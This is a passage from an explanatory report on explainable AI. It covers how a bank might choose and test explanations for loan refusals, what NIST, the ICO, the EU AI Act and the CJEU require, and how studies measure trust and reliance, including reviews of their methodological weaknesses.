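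They propose a language model that reads the question, classifies it with something like the question bank, and runs a suitable technique. They sketch a version for medical images with four techniques and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier. The model could also ask the user what she is trying to do before it chooses a technique, which would help with the ambiguous "why". They have not tested it on users, and they call for research to check their assumption that people are bad at choosing techniques.

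The harder problem is that nobody has a list of the techniques in *E*\*(*ω*). The question bank shows which methods address a type of question, but those methods can still give an answer that is unfaithful or that the reader can't use. If none of the available techniques would help the applicant, the language model will still direct her to one unless its designers have included an option to select none.

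### Testing candidates on the task

Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, set out a workflow that doesn't require knowing the best method in advance. The researcher defines a concrete use with help from people who know the field, then selects several candidate methods, including at least one baseline that is not an explanation, such as the model's prediction alone. She compares them on the task, first narrowing the candidates with tests that need few resources and then testing the rest with real users.

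The baseline matters because people given an explanation may do well for other reasons. If loan officers catch 60% of the model's errors both with and without SHAP scores, the scores aren't helping them catch more errors.

Chen and Talwalkar's group has tried the workflow twice. In one trial, the group worked with the financial fraud detection company Feedzai and gave professional fraud analysts real past transactions with known outcomes. LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter brought no improvement over the model's score alone. The study was slow and hard to organise because the analysts had to take time from their normal work.

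The group's second trial, on matching conference submissions with suitable reviewers, used a substitute task and ordinary participants. Most people who saw highlights from standard explanation methods thought the highlights helped, but they made worse decisions than people without them. The group's own tool, which highlighted similar passages in the two documents without explaining the model, outperformed both the standard explanations and the baseline.

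That result suggests an option many banks would overlook, which is to show loan officers the income on file next to the income on the payslip. This might help them catch more errors than any explanation of how the model works.

To reduce the need for user studies, Chen and Talwalkar propose training a separate model to do the user's task. For fraud detection, the model receives the transaction, the score and the explanation, and learns to predict whether the transaction was fraudulent. If including the explanation doesn't improve the model's accuracy, the explanation probably adds little useful information to the transaction and score. On Feedzai's data, the results matched the disappointing findings of the analyst study. The method can screen candidate explanations, but it doesn't imitate people, who may ignore useful information or draw the wrong conclusion from it.

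This workflow comes closest of all the guidance for practitioners to setting a pass mark, since it requires a method to beat the baseline, but it does not specify by how much. A trial with few users may miss a real difference, so the developer has to decide beforehand how large an improvement would be worth having. She also has to choose which methods to test, using the imperfect tools described above.

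### What official texts ask for

NIST's report lists four principles. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, its intended users should be able to understand these explanations, and the explanations should correctly reflect how the system works. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. This last principle, on "knowledge limits", is easy to forget when comparing explanation methods. If a freelance worker's income pattern is unlike any in the training data, having a person review the file might be better than explaining the output of the bank's model.

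Phillips and colleagues state that the first principle sets no standard of quality, and that work on measuring understanding and accuracy is ongoing. The bank could use the principles as headings for a review, but the report has no numerical threshold for failing any of them.

British organisations have more practical help. *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), by the UK data protection regulator (the ICO) and the Alan Turing Institute, distinguishes explaining why a decision was made from explaining who is responsible, what data the organisation used, and how it dealt with fairness, safety and the effects on people. It sets out a series of tasks, from choosing which of these explanations to prioritise to presenting them. It discusses particular methods, including LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, and advises caution about using black-box models. The guidance is not a statutory code,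 and it sets no score that an explanation must reach.

ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, an international technical specification, covers similar topics. Its stated scope is to describe approaches to explainability and how they apply to different stakeholders' objectives over a system's life. These descriptions could help in shortlisting methods, but they don't establish that any method works on the bank's model.

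The EU's AI Act would affect the bank if it lent to people in the EU. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing industry's European federation, confirms that systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk.

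The EU postponed these rules in July 2026. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Article 13 applies to systems like the bank's from 2 December 2027. Systems in use before then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though separate rules apply to public authorities. The Act also requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on the part that contains Article 13, and these may give more detailed instructions.

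*Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* allows a person, such as the applicant, to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

It is unclear whether she can use this right yet. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a copy of the original text, gives a starting date of 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 86*, which includes the amendments, places the article in Chapter IX, while the postponement covers parts of Chapter III. On that reading, the right already applies. But it depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. The exemption for older systems refers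 to the whole regulation, so it may also cover this article.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The bank could test whether its explanations do this, although Article 86 doesn't contain such a test.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made the most specific demands when interpreting an older law, the GDPR. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.

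The words "actually applied" come close to a requirement of faithfulness. A letter that gave low income as the reason when the model had relied on postcode would not describe the procedure applied, even if it sounded sensible. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that the court also rejected complex formulas and detailed step-by-step descriptions as not concise and intelligible enough. A long printout would therefore fail even if it were accurate.

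The court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, but it did not require this. Such information is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company cannot refuse an explanation merely by calling its model a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

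| Text | Status | Does it name a method? | Does it set a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's four principles | Voluntary | Surveys kinds of method | No |
| ICO and Alan Turing Institute | Guidance | Discusses several | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 | Voluntary | Describes approaches | None in its stated scope |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Duty on the provider | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Duty on the organisation using the system | No | No |
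| C-203/22, on the GDPR | Binding interpretation | Suggests showing the effect of different data | Rules out a bare algorithm, but sets no score |

There are reasons to write laws this way. A statute that required SHAP would have settled by law a choice that researchers still dispute, and a hospital and a bank may need different explanations. But a bank can't tell from the text whether its letter is good enough, and may not find out until somebody sues.

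An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may add little to the GDPR in practice. Article 86 might still help when a loan officer makes the final decision, because it covers any decision taken on the basis of a high-risk system's output, while the GDPR's rule covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The difference may be small for credit, since the CJEU held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

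### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

The bank would avoid many of these choices if it used a scorecard. Rudin argues for interpretable models of this kind in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She reasons that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it matched the model in every case, it would amount to the same model and the bank could use it directly. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them.

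The bank would lose little by giving up the black box if a readable model could be just as accurate. Rudin argues that it usually can be when the data are tables of meaningful facts. She reasons that a dataset often allows many models with almost the same accuracy, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. Her examples include a few rules, based mainly on age and past offences, that predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system. She and her colleagues also submitted a readable lending model to a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, and reported that it was as accurate as neural networks.

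This is good evidence that such models can exist, but it doesn't guarantee one for every bank. Finding an accurate and compact model can take more skill and computing than training a black box. A bank that buys its model from a supplier may not be able to replace it, and the supplier may profit from keeping the model secret. The case for such models is weaker for photographs or free text, because single pixels and words mean little on their own.

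Even with a readable model, the bank must decide which reasons to put in the letter. Suppose an applicant gets 60 points for income, where the maximum is 100 and the average is 65, and 10 points for her payment record, where the maximum is 40 and the average is 30. She is 40 points below the maximum on income and 30 below it on payments, so by that measure income was the main reason for the refusal. But she is 5 points below the average on income and 20 below it on payments, which makes her payment record the main reason. The answer depends on the reference case, as it does with SHAP.

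But the bank can now show her the whole calculation, and she can check it. With a black box, she would have to take either reason on trust. For a loan model, it seems reasonable for the developer to build a good scorecard first, compare it with the black box on past borrowers who weren't in the training data, and keep the black box and look for explanation methods only if the scorecard is clearly worse or the bank can't use it.

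### The refused applicant, step by step

Suppose the bank has to keep using a supplier's black-box model for another two years. The bank refuses an applicant whose income it has recorded as £30,000. She earns £38,000, but neither she nor the bank knows the record is wrong.

The developer begins by finding out what the letter is for. She uses the question bank to talk to a few people the bank has refused, and they all ask why they were turned down. When she asks what they would do with the answer, some say they want to improve their chances next time, and others say they suspect the bank has its facts wrong. She decides this letter must above all help people find an error in their file that could have affected the decision. She writes down that purpose, who the reader is and the question the letter must answer.

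She considers two candidate letters. One lists the three inputs with the most negative SHAP scores. The other gives a counterfactual: the bank would have approved the loan at an income of £45,000. As a baseline, she drafts a third letter with the decision and the facts on file but no reasons. Both candidates include the same facts, because the counterfactual alone would not show that the bank had recorded an income of £30,000.

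She then runs the automatic checks. For the counterfactual, she reruns the model at £45,000 and at several higher incomes, because a flexible model could approve an applicant at one income and refuse them at a higher one. For SHAP, she fixes the reference sample in advance, then redraws it a few times to see whether the three inputs stay the same. She also applies the checks described earlier, which use shuffled repayment records and invented applicants. Only methods that pass go on to the user test.

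For the user test, she recruits people who have applied for credit, not bank staff, and gives each an invented identity with payslips and other papers. Each person gets one of the three letters at random, and half the files contain a wrong figure. She records how many people object to the wrong figure, how many object when nothing is wrong, and how sure they are. She needs about 170 people per letter with a wrong figure in their file to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 50% to 65%, at the usual 5% significance level. Since only half the files contain a wrong figure, she needs about 340 people per letter in total.

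Before seeing any results, she writes down her criteria for rejecting a method. She will reject it unless its explanations raise the share of errors people catch by at least ten percentage points over the letter without reasons, and the increase is statistically significant. She will also reject any letter that noticeably increases mistaken objections, or that makes people more confident without making them right more often. The bank chose the ten-point threshold itself because none of the official texts gives a figure.

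If people caught 50% of errors with the facts alone, 53% with the SHAP letter and 68% with the counterfactual, the counterfactual would pass the test and the bank would drop the SHAP letter. The counterfactual's likely gain over the facts alone would be between 8 and 28 points. The SHAP letter's true effect might be anything from 8 points worse to 14 points better, so the test wouldn't have shown that it helps or that it is useless.

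If both had failed, a bank under EU law could not send only the facts, because the CJEU requires it to explain which facts it used and how it used them. The bank could design and test another explanation, perhaps one made for this task, like the highlights for matching papers. If that also failed, it would have a strong reason to replace the supplier's model with one it can explain.

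## How are trust, confidence and reliance measured?

Suppose an explanation passes the automatic checks and the bank now wants to know how it affects the loan officers. The bank can ask them how much they trust the model and how sure they are of each decision, and record what they decide. The results may not agree, because an explanation can raise an officer's trust without changing any of his decisions.

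### Asking people how much they trust a system

People answering a trust questionnaire usually rate how far they agree with a series of statements. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a widely used questionnaire for automated systems in 2000. Its twelve statements, each rated from 1 to 7, include "The system is deceptive" and "The system is dependable". Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire measures trust itself with statements such as "I trust the system". It also covers factors that might lead to trust, including the respondent's view of the developers ("The developers are trustworthy") and general attitude to automation ("One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems"). Robert Hoffman and colleagues wrote a scale specifically for explainable AI, which includes a statement about feeling safe in relying on the tool for correct answers.

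Other studies measure trust by having participants rate a single statement. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food", rated from 1 to 5. A single rating is quick enough to repeat during a task, but it doesn't show whether the person trusts the software, its makers or computers in general. Two studies that both report a rise in trust may therefore have measured different things.

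A single score also can't show whether trust is calibrated. If an explanation raises an officer's rating from 4 to 5 out of 7, that is an improvement only if he had underrated the model. The bank would learn more by asking him how much he trusts the model for salaried applicants and for self-employed ones, then comparing his answers with the model's error rate for each group.

Self-reports predict people's behaviour only moderately well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. Their answers therefore accounted for about 18% (0.425 squared) of the variation in how often they followed the advice. They might account for less of the variation in how well people judged the advice, since following it is only sometimes right.

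### Asking people how sure they are

User confidence is easier to check, because researchers can compare it with the outcome. If an officer says he is 90% sure, on average, across 50 files but is right on 35 of them, or 70%, he is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If an explanation raises his average confidence to 95% and he still gets 35 right, his overconfidence grows to 25 points.

The bank could run this test only on past loans it approved, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

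A confidence rating can mislead if it isn't compared with how well participants performed. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which participants who were more confident in their performance tended to perform worse.

### Watching what people do

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of a person's decisions that match the system's advice. But an officer who agrees with the model on 90 files out of 100 might have reached the same decision on 85 of them without it. Many researchers therefore ask for a decision before and after showing the advice, so they can calculate how often people who first disagreed with the system switch to its answer.

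*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tested whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Twenty used this two-step procedure at least in part. Eight reported how often people agreed with the advice and eight reported how often they switched their answers, but neither figure shows whether the advice was right. Most of the studies also collected ratings, including eight that asked about confidence, five that used a Trust in Automation measure and four that used another trust rating.

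Researchers can account for the quality of the advice by sorting the disagreements into four outcomes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes these outcomes, following a scheme that Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023.

| Officer's first decision | Model's advice | What the officer does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance |
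| Wrong | Right | Keeps his decision | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps his decision | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Overreliance |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where he was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which he kept his decision, out of those where he was right at first and the AI was wrong:

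$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{correct AI reliance}}{\text{correct AI reliance} + \text{incorrect self-reliance}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{correct self-reliance} + \text{overreliance}}$$

Both leave out cases where the officer and the model agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether he relied on the model or simply held the same view.

Ideally, RAIR and RSR would both equal 1. An officer who always switches has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who never switches has the reverse. An officer who tosses a coin after each disagreement would score about 0.5 on both. None of these officers can tell good advice from bad, and their two scores add up to 1. A total above 1 means that the officer switches more often when the advice is right than when it is wrong.

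### Why accuracy alone can mislead

Suppose an officer at first disagrees with the model on 30 files. The model is right on 20 of them, and he is right on the other 10. With explanations, his RAIR rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and his RSR falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The table shows the effect on his decisions, and what the effect would be if the model were right on 10 files and he were right on 20.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
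|---|---|---|
| **20 files where the model is right, 10 where it is wrong** | | |
| Rightly switches | 10 | 16 |
| Rightly keeps his decision | 7 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 17 | 20 |
| **10 files where the model is right, 20 where it is wrong** | | |
| Rightly switches | 5 | 8 |
| Rightly keeps his decision | 14 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 19 | 16 |

In the first case, he gets three more files right with the explanations, but only because he has become more compliant. He used to switch on 50% of the files where the model was right and 30% of those where it was wrong, and now he switches on 80% and 60%. Both rates rose by 30 points, so the gap between them is still 20 points and the two scores still add up to 1.2.

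If the model is right in *n*₁ of the disagreements and wrong in *n*₂, the number of correct decisions is

$$C = n_1 \cdot \text{RAIR} + n_2 \cdot \text{RSR}$$

When explanations raise both switching rates by the same amount *δ*, RAIR rises by *δ* and RSR falls by *δ*, so *C* changes by *δ*(*n*₁ − *n*₂). With these numbers, people make 0.3 × 10 = 3 more correct decisions in the first case and 3 fewer in the second. A researcher could therefore make explanations look good just by choosing a task on which the AI is usually right when people disagree with it.

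The same pattern can appear in real experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

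Reporting both RAIR and RSR reveals trade-offs that a single accuracy figure might hide. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples produced a higher RAIR than feature-only explanations, but a lower RSR than no explanation.

### Problems with the reliance measures

These scores can be based on very few cases. Suppose an officer reviews 24 files and the model is wrong on six. If his first answer was right on four of those six, his RSR is based on only those four files, and one careless click changes it by 0.25. If his first answer was wrong on all six, his RSR can't be calculated.

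The two-step procedure may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. According to Buçinca and colleagues, Green and Chen compared several ways of presenting advice and found that people did best when they had to make their own decision first. If a bank's officers normally see the model's recommendation as soon as they open the file, an experiment that makes them decide first could underestimate how often they follow bad advice at work.

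Researchers also count overreliance in different ways. In the first case above, before the explanations, the officer switched to the wrong answer on 3 of the 10 files where he had been right, or 30%. One formula given by Raees and Papangelis divides the same 3 files by all 30 disagreements, which gives 10%. An older approach counts every case in which the person ends up with the AI's wrong answer, even if he agreed with it from the start. If there were five more files where the officer and the model made the same mistake and he kept his answer, he would have followed wrong advice on 8 files out of 15, or 53%. Anyone comparing overreliance across studies has to check which method each study used.

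When people make estimates instead of yes-or-no decisions, researchers can measure how far they move towards the advice. If a loan officer first puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 60%, sees the model's estimate of 80% and settles on 70%, he has moved half the distance. As with switching, this doesn't show whether he should have moved.

### When people like the less useful explanation

Some studies use a proxy task, in which people predict what the AI will do instead of making real decisions. In the bank, officers would guess from an explanation whether the model will approve an applicant. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether the results of such a task carry over to a real one, and whether people's preferences predict how well they perform.

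Online participants in the US saw 24 pictures of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. For half of the pictures, participants saw an explanation that showed four similar plates with known fat content, and for the rest they saw one that listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

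In the proxy task, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Eighteen had no help from the AI, 19 saw only its recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with explanations.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the proxy task (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust in the real task (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
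| Correct in the real task when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct in the real task when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People doing a proxy task, predicting the AI's answers, trusted it more when it showed similar plates, while people making their own decisions trusted it more when it listed ingredients. A designer who relied on the proxy task would have picked the explanation that real users trusted less. Choosing by real users' trust would have favored the ingredient lists, even though these left users worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the ingredient lists took more effort to check, so people who didn't have to check them accepted the AI's recommendation.

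The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. Still, the differences in trust are small, and the study compared only two kinds of explanation on one subject. The difference in overall accuracy was also small, because the AI was usually right. The figures in the table work out to about 74% correct answers with similar plates and 73% with ingredients. If the AI had been wrong half the time and people had behaved the same way, the figures would have been about 71% and 65%.

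In one comparison in this experiment, higher trust did go with better decisions. People who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than those who saw only its recommendation (3.56 against 3.17) and made more correct decisions (74% against 68%). But the evidence for the gain in accuracy is weak. Only 19 people saw the recommendation alone, and the statistical test seems to have treated all 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

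Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to do the real task while saying their thoughts aloud, a common way to test software. Eight preferred the similar plates, as most people in the proxy task had. The group was tiny, but the researchers think talking made participants pay more attention to the explanations than they otherwise would have. A bank might have the same problem if it tests explanations by having someone sit next to an officer and ask what he is thinking.

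### Who takes part, and what they are compared with

Even a good measure is of little use in a badly designed study. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 papers on explainable AI that included user studies. They report that most studies lacked a comparison with a baseline or placebo explanations, and that most had participants and settings unlike those in real use. They also found that most were hard to reproduce and did not discuss their limitations.

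A baseline group sees the AI's advice alone, as in Chen and Talwalkar's workflow. A placebo group also sees text that reads like an explanation but gives no information about the decision, such as "The model refused this application after assessing the applicant's details". If this sentence raises officers' trust as much as SHAP scores do, the content of the scores probably didn't cause the increase.

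In the smaller review, by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used crowd workers or other lay people, and about 45% gave participants tasks unrelated to what they knew. Seven studies used a simulated AI instead of a real one. Crowd workers may be reasonable stand-ins for loan applicants, who are mostly non-experts too, but they are poor stand-ins for loan officers. Crowd workers also have little to lose. If trust is an attitude towards a system when something is at stake, it is doubtful whether they can show much of it by judging the fat in someone else's meal.

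Participants also come from a narrow range of countries. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, examined 206 user studies published between 2012 and mid-2022. Ninety-nine of them (48.1%) did not report where their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 (81.3%) had participants only from Western, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, and 75 (70.1%) drew conclusions about users or people in general.

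The narrow range may matter because people in different cultures may want different explanations. Peters and Carman cite psychological research in which Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's character or beliefs, while people in countries such as India, Korea and China more often mentioned social norms or circumstances. Almost 90% of the 206 studies tested explanations of what happened inside the model. A loan applicant who preferred explanations based on norms or circumstances might want to hear about the bank's lending rules and how they apply to people in her position.

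But these psychological studies are about explaining human behaviour, and people may think about a bank's software differently. None of the 206 studies compared the two kinds of explanation, so nobody knows how much the results would change with different participants. For now, the problem is that researchers draw broader conclusions than their samples allow.

*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) found that 82.5% of user studies gave no reason for their sample size. More than half (54.4%) did not ask about participants' technical background. Without that information, readers can't be sure that the participants were non-experts in machine learning.

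### Is trust the right thing to measure?

Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, argue that researchers should stop judging explanations by trust. They trace this practice to the time before deep learning, when developers understood their own systems but had to persuade a sceptical public to use them. An explanation counted as good if it made people accept the system's recommendations. Davis and colleagues think that the original reason for this measure has weakened because developers now need explanations to understand their own models, but that the field has kept using it.

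Their main objection is that trust should grow from experience with a system that works. Designers who choose explanations to increase trust may bypass this process and hide the system's limits. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations concealed its bias than when truthful ones revealed it. A comparison based only on a trust questionnaire would have ranked the misleading explanations higher.

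Davis and colleagues want researchers to measure usefulness instead, by comparing people who have the explanation with a randomly chosen group who do the same task without it. They also recommend measuring, where possible, how well people and the model each do alone, because a model that outperforms every combination of the two might be better used alone. For a loan model, that would also depend on whether the law allows it.

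One reason to measure trust is that people can often choose whether to use a system at all. An officer who distrusts a good model may ignore it, and then even an excellent explanation can't improve his decisions. Simone Stumpf also noted, in a talk on measurement errors at the Dagstuhl seminar summarised by Stumpf and colleagues, that appropriate trust was among DARPA's goals for explainable AI. A bank that says its explanations build trust has to measure trust to find out whether they do.

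Behaviour can also be hard to interpret without asking people for their reasons. An officer might follow the model because they trust it or only to avoid the override form. A questionnaire could distinguish these reasons, which the bank would need to know before deciding whether to change the explanation or the form.

Applicants are a harder case because they don't choose whether to follow the model's advice, so RAIR and RSR don't apply to them. Davis and colleagues suggest testing whether people can challenge a decision or work out how to get a better one. The trial of refusal letters in the previous section did this by counting how many people objected to a wrong figure in their file. An applicant's trust in the bank may still matter to both of them, but it could rise because a friendly letter persuaded her not to check.

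The objection to measuring trust is therefore convincing when researchers measure only trust or treat any increase in it as a success, but less convincing as a reason not to ask about trust at all. Buçinca and colleagues, whose experiment is often useful to the critics, say that ratings of trust and preference should complement performance measures, not replace them.

Davis and colleagues make an exception for long-term studies of a whole system in real use. For example, a bank could ask its loan officers every few months how much they trust the model and compare their answers with the model's record. Over time, the officers would see some of the loans it recommended go unpaid, so their trust would depend less on how convincing the explanations sounded.

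## Do explanations make non-experts trust an AI system more?

On average, explanations slightly increase the trust that non-experts report on questionnaires. But in some experiments explanations left trust unchanged, and in a few they lowered it, so the bank can't assume that adding reasons to its letters will make applicants trust it more.

### The average across 90 studies

Atf and Lewis (2025) combined the results of 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* They searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both "explainability" and "trust", found 1,305 results, and kept the studies that reported suitable statistics. The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

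Squaring this correlation gives about 0.04, so explainability accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. Suppose the bank sent half its applicants a letter with an explanation and half a letter without one, and found a correlation of this size. If it picked one person at random from each group, the person with the explanation would report more trust about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

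The 90 results differ by far more than chance would produce. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, which means that about 78% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies, and the rest comes from chance in who took part. I² doesn't measure the size of those differences, but Atf and Lewis also estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, which implies that most of them lie between about 0 and 0.4. Explainability may therefore be unrelated to trust in some settings, while in others the link may be nearly twice as strong as the average. Atf and Lewis did not test which features of a study went with a stronger link.

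The paper also contains several inconsistencies. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in some places and weak in others, although anything from 0.1 to 0.3 is weak on the scale they cite. They give a second estimate of 0.194, with a confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.210 and a test statistic (Z) of 7.68, but that Z would mean a wider interval, from about 0.15 to 0.24. These inconsistencies hardly change the conclusion. A more serious concern is that 30 of the 90 studies apparently measured trust through interviews and observation. Atf and Lewis excluded qualitative studies only if they lacked statistics, so these 30 may have qualified, but the paper doesn't explain how they got correlations from interviews.

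Even a perfect correlation between explainability and trust couldn't support their conclusion that explainability "does indeed bolster trust". One of the statistics they looked for, composite reliability, is typical of questionnaire research, so many of the 90 studies may have been surveys that asked the same people how explainable a system was and how much they trusted it. Someone who likes a system may rate it highly on both. To find out whether explanations cause trust, researchers have to randomly assign who gets one, or at least compare the same people with and without one.

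### Experiments in which trust rose

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, asked 213 people to soft-boil eggs in a simulated cooking machine. An AI system suggested values for the machine's six settings, such as the egg's mass and the altitude. The system used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to estimate which settings look promising and tries those next. The suggestions were slightly wrong, so people had to adjust them, and they had up to five attempts per egg.

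Each participant cooked three eggs without an explanation and then three with one. The explanation showed which settings to change and which to leave alone. It was a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text, and 71 people saw each format. Participants filled in the Trust in Automation questionnaire after each set.

The average trust total rose by 2.6 points, from 58.6 to 61.2. That is about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores differ. Trust rose by 3.5 points with the rules, 2.6 with the chart and 1.6 with the text, but the differences between formats were not statistically significant (p = 0.26). With 71 people per format, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference, so the title's claim that format doesn't matter is too strong.

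It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the explanations. Participants always cooked the eggs without explanations first, so they had more practice with the machine by the time they answered the second questionnaire. The explanations also told people what to do. The share of perfectly cooked eggs rose from 29% to 54%, and participants saw the result after every attempt, so they may have trusted the system more because they were succeeding. Chakraborty and colleagues accept that good results may have influenced the ratings. This effect may not carry over to lending, where a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and a refused applicant sees no good result.

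A second experiment from 2025 is closer to the bank's situation. Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, built a loan approval game in which people received recommendations from two models, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.51 with a list of important inputs, 3.87 with a more detailed explanation, and 4.22 when people could ask the system questions.

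These are large differences, but only 15 people took part, or three or four for each kind of explanation. Sunny states that this was enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but an experiment with four groups would need well over 200 people for that. Sunny also reports that the differences were statistically significant, but a standard test on 15 people, using the averages and spreads in the paper, gives a p-value of about 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper's test may have counted each person's ratings of the two models as separate evidence. The paper also gives the number of loan files as 5 in one place and 15 in another. The results could give the bank a reason to run a larger trial, but they are too weak for it to expect explanations to increase trust.

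### Understanding a system without trusting it more

People can learn how a model works and still not trust it more. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a model that decided whom to admit to a master's programme. The researchers recruited 202 people in the US online in August 2018 and kept the answers of the 199 who passed an attention check, about 70% of whom knew little or nothing about algorithms.

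The control group saw only a list of the facts that the model considered. On average, they answered 4.6 out of 12 questions about the model correctly and rated their trust in it at 4.5 out of 7. Each of the other groups explored the model through one of four interfaces. The table shows how their results differed from the control group's.

| What the interface let people do | Extra correct answers (out of 12) | Change in trust (1 to 7) |
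|---|---|---|
| Change an applicant's details and see how each fact counted | +2.87 | +0.05 |
| Change an applicant's details | +2.31 | +0.24 |
| Browse fixed examples and see how each fact counted | +1.34 | +0.24 |
| Browse fixed examples | +0.55 | +0.02 |

The interface that taught people most barely affected their trust. None of the changes in trust was statistically significant. (Nor was the smallest gain in understanding, although Cheng and colleagues write that all four were.)

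But the experiment was too small to rule out an effect the size of the average one in Atf and Lewis. On this scale, a correlation of 0.2 would correspond to a rise in trust of about half a point. With about 40 people per group, the margin of error was also about half a point, so the true effect of the second interface could be anything from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 0.8. The study is good evidence that understanding can improve a lot without a large rise in trust, but weaker evidence that explanations have no effect on trust.

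Participants' comments suggest why understanding might not be enough for trust. One thought the algorithm was reliable because it considered many factors, but was still uneasy about a machine making the final decision. Others believed that it couldn't recognise exceptions, or wanted to make their case to a person. Explaining the model doesn't answer these objections, and could even strengthen them by making it obvious that the decision came from a formula. For a loan applicant who feels this way, the right to speak to a loan officer might do more for trust than a better letter.

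People's prior knowledge may matter too. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence—Driven Symptom Checker*, Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) showed 750 people in the UK a video of a chatbot diagnosing a patient's head pain as either migraine or temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of arteries in the head. The chatbot then either listed the main symptoms behind the diagnosis, stated that 8,217 people with the same symptoms had received the same diagnosis, gave a counterfactual, or gave no reason.

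The type of explanation made no significant difference to trust for either migraine (p = 0.65) or temporal arteritis (p = 0.09). The questionnaire measured a mix of attitudes, including faith in the system, willingness to follow its advice, and satisfaction with the explanation.

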